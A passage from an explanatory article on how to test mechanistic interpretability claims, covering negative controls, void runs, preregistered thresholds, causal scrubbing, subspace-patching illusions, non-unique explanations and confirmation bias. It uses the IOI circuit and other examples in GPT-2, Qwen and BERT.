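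Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits. For the IOI and year-comparison tasks, removing every edge in the model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This happened when they replaced the missing signals with signals from a prompt with different names or years, but not when they set the signals to zero (zero ablation). They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit. A test plan therefore has to specify both the comparison group and the type of ablation, since either can change the verdict.

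### Negative controls

Random circuits are one kind of negative control, a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent if the claim is right. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a standard set of such controls under the name "mechanistic unit tests", after the small checks that programmers write for each piece of their code. The usual evidence for a circuit is that intervening on it changes the target behaviour, but a crude intervention that disrupts half the model would do that too. The protocol adds four checks:

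- **Harmless rewording.** The effect should survive a change of wording that leaves the task alone, such as "After Mary and John arrived at the store" for "When Mary and John went to the store".
- **Matched negatives.** The effect should vanish on prompts that look alike but don't call for the behaviour. For IOI, these could be sentences with three different names, where no name is repeated.
- **Off-target damage.** Removing the circuit should leave other tasks mostly intact.
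- **Cheap alternatives.** The circuit should do better than a simple method with the same budget, such as picking equally many heads at random.

Stronger interventions usually increase both the effect on the target and the damage elsewhere, so the protocol plots one against the other at several strengths. The evidence for it so far is one controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In both, results on the target alone did not reveal failures involving vocabulary and negation.

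*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components passed tests of necessity, but removing them hurt performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Someone who measured only the target task would have missed this off-target damage and called the circuits a success.

A control can also be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether a particular direction in a model's internal activity carried a cue from the prompt. A random direction with matching geometry was too weak a comparison. The harder control was a direction computed from shuffled labels, which could not track the cue. Interventions with this direction were about as large as the real ones and reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect apparently didn't depend on correct labels, but the shuffled control wasn't perfectly matched either, so the result doesn't prove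 that the original direction is unrelated to the cue.

The prediction should also state a direction. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) grouped heads that were active together and compared the effect of ablating a group with that of ablating random heads. For one group in the OLMoE model, the effect was 5.64 standard deviations from the random average, but in the wrong direction. A researcher who had predicted only "a significant difference" could have claimed that as a success.

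Sometimes the best baseline is to change nothing. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compared methods for choosing which heads to remove from GPT-2 small so that the logit difference on IOI sentences falls by a target amount, 0.5 or 1.0. The score is the average distance from that target, so lower is better. A method trained to predict this score achieved 0.833, and one that predicted average effects achieved 1.076. But every available option removed at least four heads, and removing none would have scored 0.750, better than either method. A follow-up with new prompts and a target of 1.0 included the option of removing no heads. The method trained to predict the score achieved 0.891, compared with 1.000 for removing none.

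### When an experiment is void

An experiment that goes wrong can produce the same numbers as one that finds nothing. For instance, if the model can't do the task, ablating the right heads will change little. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of language models that turn theories into code, therefore checks first whether the run went as registered, and only then whether the results support the hypothesis. Without such a rule, researchers can look at the results and call a run broken only when they dislike them. In that study, a software timeout led to three repeated runs, which broke a registered limit of one attempt. All 320 samples were valid, but the researchers still recorded the condition as not met.

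ObserverBench contains an example of a void experiment. Erramilli gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green", then repeated one of the letters. The model should favour the matching colour over the other two. The plan required 95 per cent accuracy on this choice before any work on the heads began. The model reached 92.97 per cent, so Erramilli stopped the run without looking at any attention or ablation results.

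Rather than lower the threshold, the second attempt admitted only prompts on which the model already chose the right colour by a clear margin, and 2,612 of 3,072 new prompts qualified. This was a legitimate change, made before the analysis, but it guarantees high accuracy, so the old reason for stopping can't arise again. The findings also apply only to prompts that the model handles well. Without the selection, and with the whole vocabulary to choose from, the model produced the right next token 24.45 per cent of the time.

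Erramilli was less strict in the comparison on IOI sentences described above. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 86.7 per cent of cases, below the required 90, and in only 57.8 per cent for the worst template, below the required 75. Erramilli published the results anyway, listed the failed check among the limitations, and then ran the follow-up on templates where the model reached 97.7 per cent. Either approach is acceptable, but the plan should specify which one applies.

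The final paper also needs to report void results, because otherwise a researcher could keep declaring runs void until one succeeds. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model retains during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassifies an unscoreable prediction as passed or failed.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) sets four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a trained network. The paper covers nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, but McCann first applied the thresholds to a much smaller transformer (104,448 parameters) that checks whether brackets match.

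| What the bar compares | Required | Result on the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities of explanation and model (divergence) | below 0.0001 | 1.74 times the limit |
| Weights of explanation and model (squared difference) | below 0.001 | zero by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | pass by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | pass by construction |

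The explanation was a rewritten copy of the model's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. For the two correlations, McCann's original method of predicting patching effects gave values between −0.63 and 0.59 in five training runs. McCann kept the required correlation of 0.99 but replaced the method with one that, apart from rounding, must give the measured value, so the predictions were certain to meet the requirement.

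McCann acknowledges that these passes are tautological and treats separately trained models as the real test. In that test, the correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold. Because the threshold was set in advance, the result on output probabilities counted as a failure, though a reader might have called it close enough. But setting a threshold in advance achieves little if researchers can still change what they measure.

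Two predictions about small transformers failed more clearly. A researcher had proposed that the residual stream holds a feature only if the model needs it to predict the next token, and committed forecasts to a public repository before training the models. Predicting the next step through a maze doesn't require information about where the path began. The researcher therefore forecast that a probe (a small classifier that reads a feature from the model's internal state) would identify the starting cell with accuracy at most 0.10 higher in the trained model than in an untrained one. The difference was 0.15.

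The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow for features that attention carries forward from the input. The new version predicted that a running count of large responses would be absent from a model of web-server logs, again with a limit of 0.10 on the gap. The gap was 0.29, or 0.22 after correcting for position in the sequence, so this prediction failed. A companion prediction about a carried-forward feature succeeded. Because both sets of predictions were public, readers can see how the hypothesis changed and which version each result refuted.

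Researchers in several other 2026 studies also set conditions in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, fixed six predictions with numerical thresholds for each model beforehand and reported the ones that failed. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) also fixed the wording of the claim for each possible outcome and forbade lowering a threshold later. One check required at least 25 measurable cases out of 50, and it was counted as failed because there were only 11. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers stopped one part of the work and did not start another because of conditions they had written in advance, although they admit they would have preferred otherwise.

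Forecasts can also be probabilities. A team led by the researcher who writes as TurnTrout studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The team members recorded predictions during the project, invited readers to do the same before the results were published, and promised to publish the results whatever they were. One question was whether patching could reduce how often the mouse reached the cheese by 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent without reducing how often it reached the top-right corner by more than a quarter. One reader gave probabilities of 92, 85, 70 and 55 per cent respectively. The limit on the reduction in visits to the corner is an off-target control. Such forecasts are a good record of how surprising a result was, but they don't commit anyone to abandoning a claim.

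These studies differ in who could verify that the plan came first:

| Study | Record of the plan |
|---|---|
| *What Does a Harness Repair?* | independent registry (Open Science Framework) |
| Maze paths and server logs | public repository |
| *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* | the project's own version history |
| *Located but Not Releasable* | the project's own log, with a digital fingerprint of the criteria |
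| McCann | an earlier position piece from the same project |
| Erramilli | private version history |
| TurnTrout | team members' own notes and a public list of questions |

Only the first of these plans went to an independent registry. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) studies language models but not circuits. Under its strict rules, any recorded deviation made every claim "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the researchers dropped all verdict language for that experiment. Erramilli, by contrast, states that the private record is not an independent preregistration.

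Even an independent registry only proves that a document existed at a certain time. Researchers could still have run the experiment before registering their plan, since ablating a few heads in GPT-2 small is quick. Test prompts that somebody else writes and keeps private until the plan is public would give better protection.

### A specification for the IOI circuit

The following invented plan tests the claim that Wang and colleagues' 26 heads produce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. It covers only which heads matter, not what each one does. The test uses 1,000 new sentences from ten new templates, with names that were not used to find the circuit. The MLP layers keep running, and mean ablation uses sentences with three different names, as in the original work. "Recovery" is the normalised score as a percentage.

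The experiment is void, and nobody looks at the circuit's results on the new sentences, unless all of these hold:

- The full model ranks the right name above the wrong one in at least 95 per cent of the sentences, and in at least 90 per cent for every template.
- Ablating all 144 heads brings the average logit difference to between −0.2 and 0.2. Otherwise the ablation leaks information about the answer.
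- On the original templates, the code gives a recovery between 82 and 92 per cent, close to the published 87.

If the experiment is valid, the claim passes only if it meets every bar:

| Test | Needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Circuit alone | recovery of at least 75%, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that |
| Harmless rewording | recovery of at least 60% in each of the ten templates |
| Random sets | higher recovery than at least 96 of 100 random sets of 26 heads |
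| Matched negatives | with no repeated name, an average preference between the first two names of at most 0.5 logits, in either order |
| Removal | a loss of at least 75% on IOI, and at most 25% each on comparing years and matching a verb to its subject |

The 75 per cent threshold allows for some loss on new wording. The plan above uses a confidence interval because a single number can be misleading. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's measured effect varies strongly from one input to the next. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in Google's Gemma, also bases each verdict on comparing the interval with a fixed threshold. In our plan, an interval that includes the threshold counts as a failure, so a small sample can't help the claim.

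Each random set has as many heads in each layer as the circuit does, because half of the circuit is in the last three layers and late heads affect the output most directly. Since the circuit includes 6 of the 12 heads in layer 10, a random set shares about seven heads with it on average, which makes the circuit somewhat harder to distinguish from the random sets. The removal test leaves out copying repeated text because the circuit contains induction heads, which should matter for that task too. This exclusion is made before the experiment so that it can't be used to excuse a bad result.

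Here are three invented outcomes:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name ranked higher | 98.1% | 97.6% | 91.2% |
| Other validity conditions | met | met | met |
| Recovery (95% interval) | 84% (81 to 87) | 83% (80 to 86) | not examined |
| Lowest recovery in a template | 71% | 38% | not examined |
| Random sets beaten | 100 | 100 | not examined |
| Preference without a repeated name | 0.2 | 0.3 | not examined |
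| Loss on IOI after removal | 88% | 86% | not examined |
| Largest loss on another task | 12% | 15% | not examined |
| **Verdict** | **pass** | **fail** | **void** |

Run B fails because of one template, although its average is nearly as good as run A's. The researcher may suspect that this template is odd and propose a narrower claim that excludes such sentences. That claim needs another test on new sentences, and run B still counts as a failure. Run C is void because its accuracy is too low for the circuit's score to be informative. The researcher can choose clearer templates and start again, as long as they report the void run in the paper.

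### Exploring first, confirming later

One objection is that stating pass and fail conditions in advance doesn't help researchers discover anything. A researcher still searching for a circuit doesn't know which heads to name and so has no prediction to register. Wang and colleagues, for example, found the backup name movers by investigating a surprise they couldn't have planned for.

Researchers can still register a test of what a search finds, even though the objection holds for the search itself. They explore freely on one part of the data, write down the claim and its pass and fail criteria, and only then test it on another part they have not yet looked at. Interpretability researchers are well placed to do this because they can usually generate as many prompts as they need. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, already supplies separate training and validation data for each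 of its tasks, including IOI.

Erramilli's work on Qwen2.5-7B shows the procedure in practice:

1. Rank all 784 heads by how strongly they attend to the right colour.
2. Ablate the top 32 one at a time on separate prompts, and choose eight.
3. Pair each of the eight with a control head from the same layer that has similar attention and output size but little of the copying pattern.
4. Ablate both groups on 256 further prompts.

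The eight chosen heads reduced the model's preference for the correct colour much more than the controls did, which attention scores alone could not have shown. The final test could also have failed, whereas testing the heads on the prompts used to choose them would almost certainly have made them look good.

The confirmation data work only once. If the claim fails and the researcher adjusts it until it passes on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the exploration. Fresh prompts also can't show whether a finding is peculiar to one trained model, because the weights stay the same. Testing that requires models nobody has examined yet. For *Natural Ungrokking*, the researchers trained three extra models from different random starting points and have not evaluated them, so that their last registered predictions can still be tested and could fail.

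## Testing what a component is said to do

The invented plan for the IOI circuit would give the same result if the labels "name mover" and "induction head" were swapped in Wang and colleagues' table. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if each of its intermediate steps also matches what the model computes at the corresponding layer, which is what a test of a component's claimed role needs to check.

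### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It turns a claim about roles into a prediction about which activations one can swap without changing the behaviour. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph, in which each node states what some part of the model computes, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on an input.
2. For each part that has a role in the hypothesis, swap in its activation from another input for which the hypothesis gives that node the same value.
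3. For each part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, swap in its activation from any input at all.
4. Repeat this for many inputs, and compare the average error with that of the untouched model.

If a head encodes only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 5 can substitute for its activation for 8, but not for its activation for 2.

A small program adds three digits x, y and z. Part A computes x + y, and part B adds z to the result. For the input (2, 5, 1), the output is 8. The right hypothesis is that the program works this way. A wrong one is that A computes x + z and B then adds y.

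| Hypothesis | A's value comes from | B's digit comes from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computes x + y, B adds z | (3, 4, 9), where x + y is also 7 | (6, 0, 1), where z is also 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| A computes x + z, B adds y | (0, 4, 3), where x + z is also 3 | (7, 5, 6), where y is also 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

In the second row, A still adds x and y whatever the hypothesis claims, so it outputs 0 + 4, and B still adds z, which is 6. The output changes, so the hypothesis fails. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a larger version of this test, with a program that adds four digits and a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order gave a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the error grew as a hypothesis got more of the additions wrong.

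The same method would apply to the IOI circuit. If the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from any sentence that has the repeated name in the same place should not affect performance, even if the names differ. The swap would probably lower performance somewhat, because the heads also pass on some information about the name itself.

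Some wrong hypotheses survive causal scrubbing, partly because the method can't distinguish two procedures that compute the same function. If the hypothesis says that one part of a network sorts a list, it passes regardless of which sorting procedure the network uses, and a reader with a particular procedure in mind may take the result as support for it. The method also can't distinguish procedures that agree on the test inputs but differ on others.

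A more serious problem is that errors can cancel. In another example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the task is to add up a list whose last number is always +1 or −1. The model gets every answer wrong, because it adds 2 to the correct sum. The hypothesis says that the last number is irrelevant, which is false, but scrubbing leaves the average error unchanged:

| Last number | After the swap | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
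|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| either | unchanged | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | **2** | **2** |

Random labels give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis appears to explain all of the model's performance. Checking individual inputs would show that it is false, since half of the errors changed. Cancellation is possible here only because the model makes mistakes that a swap can repair. With scores based on the average logit difference, cancellation can happen even if the model always prefers the right name.

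A reader's comment on the post defends the method, arguing that scrubbing tests one demanding prediction of the hypothesis. False hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, but if the prediction fails, it is hard to see how the hypothesis could still be true. A failed scrub is therefore strong evidence against a claim about a component's role, while a successful one supports the claim only to the extent that rival claims would have failed the same test.

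### Comparing the steps as well as the answer

Causal scrubbing judges a hypothesis by the model's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper at ICML 2025, argue that one should also compare the intermediate states directly. They cut the model and its explanation into the same number of steps and define two translations between them. One, α, turns the model's activations into the symbols that the explanation uses. The other, γ, turns symbols back into activations. An explanation must then satisfy four axioms:

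| | One step by itself | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The internal state matches | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| The model's output survives a substitution | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

For the first i steps and an input x, the two axioms in the last column require these equalities:

> α(model's state after i steps) = explanation's state after i steps
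>
> rest of the model, run on γ(explanation's state after i steps) = model's output on x

Each equality is allowed to fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Researchers can estimate the failure rate by counting failures on a test set. The two columns differ because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ is true or x₁ is false", and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the first layer collects the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer's MLP test different assignments of true and false to the variables. If any of these neurons fires, the model predicts that the formula has a solution.

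They compared two readings of the neurons. In the simple one, each neuron has its own list of assignments and fires if any of them solves the formula. The second uses decision trees, which let an assignment count against firing as well as for it.

| Failures (upper limit of a 95% confidence interval) | Simple reading | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state of the 34 neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
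| Model's answer changes after the substitution | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Anyone who looked only at the answers would choose the simple reading, although it gets the internal state wrong for almost a third of the formulas. Detecting such errors is the main thing the axioms add to scrubbing.

The result also depends on the translations, which the researcher chooses. In this study, α counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but γ sets active neurons to 2. Without that boost, substituting the simple reading changed 13.5 per cent of the answers and substituting the decision trees changed 24.9 per cent. The result varied even more for a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The intermediate values there are continuous, so the researcher has to decide when two of them count as equal. When Palumbo and colleagues treated values as equal if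 the difference did not affect later steps, ε was 0.000335. When they rounded one intermediate step to a single decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible value. The first rule may be reasonable, but using it again means judging internal states by their consequences. A plan for such a test should fix both translations in advance.

The authors regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A complete check also requires an explanation for every step of the model, and the account of the IOI circuit does not explain the MLP layers.

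### Moving a head's state into another prompt

When there is no complete explanation, researchers can still test what a single head does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, arranges the evidence for a head's role as a ladder of four tests:

1. **Necessity.** Ablating the head damages the behaviour.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's activation.
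3. **Same-prompt repair.** After the ablation, restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the first computation instead.

A component that passes one test may fail the next. Quirke's main example is Qwen2.5-7B answering questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 4:00?" Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with 0.486 on the worst-affected other task. The leading head, head 0 in layer 0, affects the answer while the model reads the question. Restoring its activation at positions in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%. The representation audit also found that a classifier could read task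 information from the selected heads.

Quirke tested whether the head sends an "add" instruction to the rest of the model by moving its activation from an addition question ("after") into a matching subtraction question ("before"). The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But it rose by 1.338 in a negative control, where the activation came from a question asking for the same computation as the target and so had no new operation to transfer. Implausible answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head evidently carries a lot of general information about its prompt, and the experiment gives no sign that it carries "add" as a separate instruction.

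Other heads failed more quietly:

| Model and task | Layer, head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, properties of digits | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, comparisons | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B, comparisons | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral-7B, dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

A label can also be wrong because it is too specific. Head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen looked like an arithmetic head because ablating it hurt arithmetic the most in the first screening. But nearly all of its contribution comes at the answer positions, and in a later check with generated answers, ablating it damaged other tasks, mainly the questions about times, as much as it damaged arithmetic. Quirke describes the head as supporting the answer, whatever the operation.

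The failed transfers are stronger evidence if the method could have detected a success. Quirke ran two positive controls, tests in which the effect should appear. The first used a function vector, a direction computed from worked examples that can make a model perform a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80 per cent, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The second control used three small transformers trained to add and subtract. Only one developed a compact internal state for the operation. In that model, the intervention raised the rate of successful overrides from 4 to 94 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control.

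Neither control matches the main experiment, where a head's activation has to override an explicit instruction in a large model. The heads may hold no portable instruction, or the method may be unable to move one in this setting. Quirke says the results don't establish that the heads lack one. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task and fixed templates. The main transfer results lack complete confidence intervals, and the work is a single-author preprint.

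Transfer is also too strict a test for some role claims. A head might help select an operation without storing the choice in a form that works in another prompt. But a claim that a head sends a particular signal implies that the signal will have its effect in other prompts too. Wang and colleagues' name-swapping experiment with the S-inhibition heads showed that such claims can pass the test.

### Patching a single direction

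A head or an MLP layer may carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers often look for a role in only part of its activation. They choose a direction v in the space of activations, which is a vector of length 1, and patch only the part of the activation that lies along it. To patch from input A into input B:

> new activation = act(B) + (v · act(A) − v · act(B)) v

Patching along v leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that v may not encode the repeated name's position, even if patching along v makes the model behave as though the name had changed places.

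They illustrate the problem with a network that simply returns its input x. It has three hidden units:

> h = (x, 0, x)  and  output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same output as for the input 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch used the first unit's information about the input to activate the second unit.

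This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, the matrix W₂ maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), an automated method, to find the direction that best transferred the position of the names. They did the same in the residual stream after that layer, then removed the part of each direction they considered disconnected. The table gives the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

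| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. The search found a more effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction can hardly be evidence of something the layer learned. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, since all information at a position has to pass through it. They also recommend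 confirming a direction's role with evidence beyond the change in output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so the correct direction fails the test.

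This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues using the connected part at its original length, which is less than 1. If one first rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes. But the same rescaling restores the full effect for the supposedly illusory direction. Only one direction of the hidden space affects this network's output, so the connected part of any direction points the same way once rescaled. The toy network therefore shows how a patch can activate a dormant unit, but it can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

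The dispute about GPT-2 small is partly about what counts as a pass. The MLP direction removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference but changed the preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, and say they routinely see much higher rates, such as 85 per cent in one study of a larger model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component that shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' own run gave rates of about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. Both groups thus agree that the MLP does not normally carry the names' position. The MLP direction would have failed a test, set before the search, that required, say, 50 per cent changed answers, but would have passed one that required a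 large drop in logit difference.

A strict pass mark can also miss partial effects. Wu and colleagues searched each head in layer 8 separately for the position of the names, and changed 0 per cent of the answers each time, even with the two S-inhibition heads in that layer. They conclude that many heads carry the information jointly. It is also possible that a single head shifts the preference too little to change the name, which this measure would score as zero.

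Makelov and colleagues also found patches that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect vanished without the disconnected part. The criticism is stronger here because they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just force one answer, so it shouldn't be taken for the place where the model stores the fact. The IOI directions don't have this weakness because they were tested on new names and sentence templates.

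### When several explanations fit

In the dispute over directions, both sides assume that there is some fact about which components carry the position of the names. Even if there is, the usual criteria may not single it out, as with the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, where many circuits and readings fitted equally well. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for instance:

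> (A or B) and not (A and B)
>
> (A and not B) or (B and not A)

One study first searched for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. It then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

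Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, though not beyond four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

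Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite view, that each network contains one underlying explanation of its behaviour, consisting of its own internal computations, and that researchers should try to extract it. If they are right, a claim about a component's role can be true or false. But this does not yet help researchers choose between two simplified accounts that both match the activations, as the readings in the XOR network were required to do.

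Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. They interpret part of the defence of DAS as taking this view. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network and giving causal reasons for leaving any part out. They also consider it possible that a single explanation is unattainable. Similarly, classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

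The pragmatic view works well for someone who only wants to stop a behaviour on familiar prompts, since two accounts that lead to the same ablation are equally useful for that purpose. It works less well for safety, where people want to know what a model will do in untested situations. Two accounts of a network can give the same predictions for every prompt in the test set but different predictions for a new one. If researchers can construct such a prompt, running the model on it will rule out at least one of the accounts.

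## How confirmation bias enters circuit analysis

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and to accept it more readily than evidence against them. In circuit analysis, it can lead researchers to keep the explanation they expected to find when several fit the same measurements. It can affect every step of a study, from the choice of task to the final check, even when no one means to cheat.

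A software bug can hide a real mechanism as easily as it can suggest a false one, whatever the researcher hopes to find. An Anthropic researcher has acknowledged that a bug in a software library led to a misreading of the induction heads in a two-layer model in Elhage and colleagues' paper. But if researchers look for bugs only after a disappointing result, the errors that remain will mostly be those that agree with their expectations.

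Circuit analysis leaves plenty of room for this. Someone studying the IOI circuit can choose between zero, mean and resample ablation, between two measures of performance (the logit difference, or how often the circuit gives the model's answer), between scoring whole components or single connections, and between, say, three sets of sentences. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible analyses. If a false claim had a 5 per cent chance of passing each of them, and these chances were independent, then:

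> P(at least one pass) = 1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84

The real figure would be lower because the analyses overlap. But researchers can bias the result without running all 36, by stopping when it looks right and continuing to adjust the analysis when it doesn't.

Few studies seem to have directly measured confirmation bias among interpretability researchers. Such a study would have to give researchers the same data with different hypotheses and check whether their conclusions differ. Most of the evidence is indirect and concerns how much results depend on choices left to the researcher, or how often convincing patterns appear where there is nothing to find.

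### The task and the text

Researchers naturally start with a task for which they can already imagine an algorithm, and write prompts that contain little else. The same Anthropic researcher once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. The researcher immediately found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations, but these did not hold up on the full range of training text. The components that had seemed to have a role in arithmetic all did other things too, and often did those mainly. The researcher describes this as a very casual investigation, so it is only an anecdote, but there is a more careful study of the same problem.

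In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined whether single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, had meanings that people could recognise. For each neuron, they collected the sentences that activated it most strongly. In a set of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions could have concluded that the neuron represented songs.

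To find out how common this was, the team showed labellers sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, some contained those with the highest activations along a random direction in BERT's activation space, and some contained randomly chosen sentences. The labellers knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were looking at.

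| Ten sentences | Both labellers saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 4 | 11 | 14 |

Random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a particular neuron has its own meaning. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is mainly due to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the top sentences in any direction tend to be near each other and similar.

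The labellers mostly agreed, and the patterns were really there in the sentences, so most of this illusion is not confirmation bias. The last row of the table comes closer to measuring bias. At least one labeller saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Some of these patterns may be real, since a dataset of Wikipedia passages covers some topics more than others, but the labellers disagreed about 11 of the sets. People who expect to find a pattern in ten sentences will evidently often find one, even when they don't know which sets are supposed to have one.

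### Metric, threshold and settings

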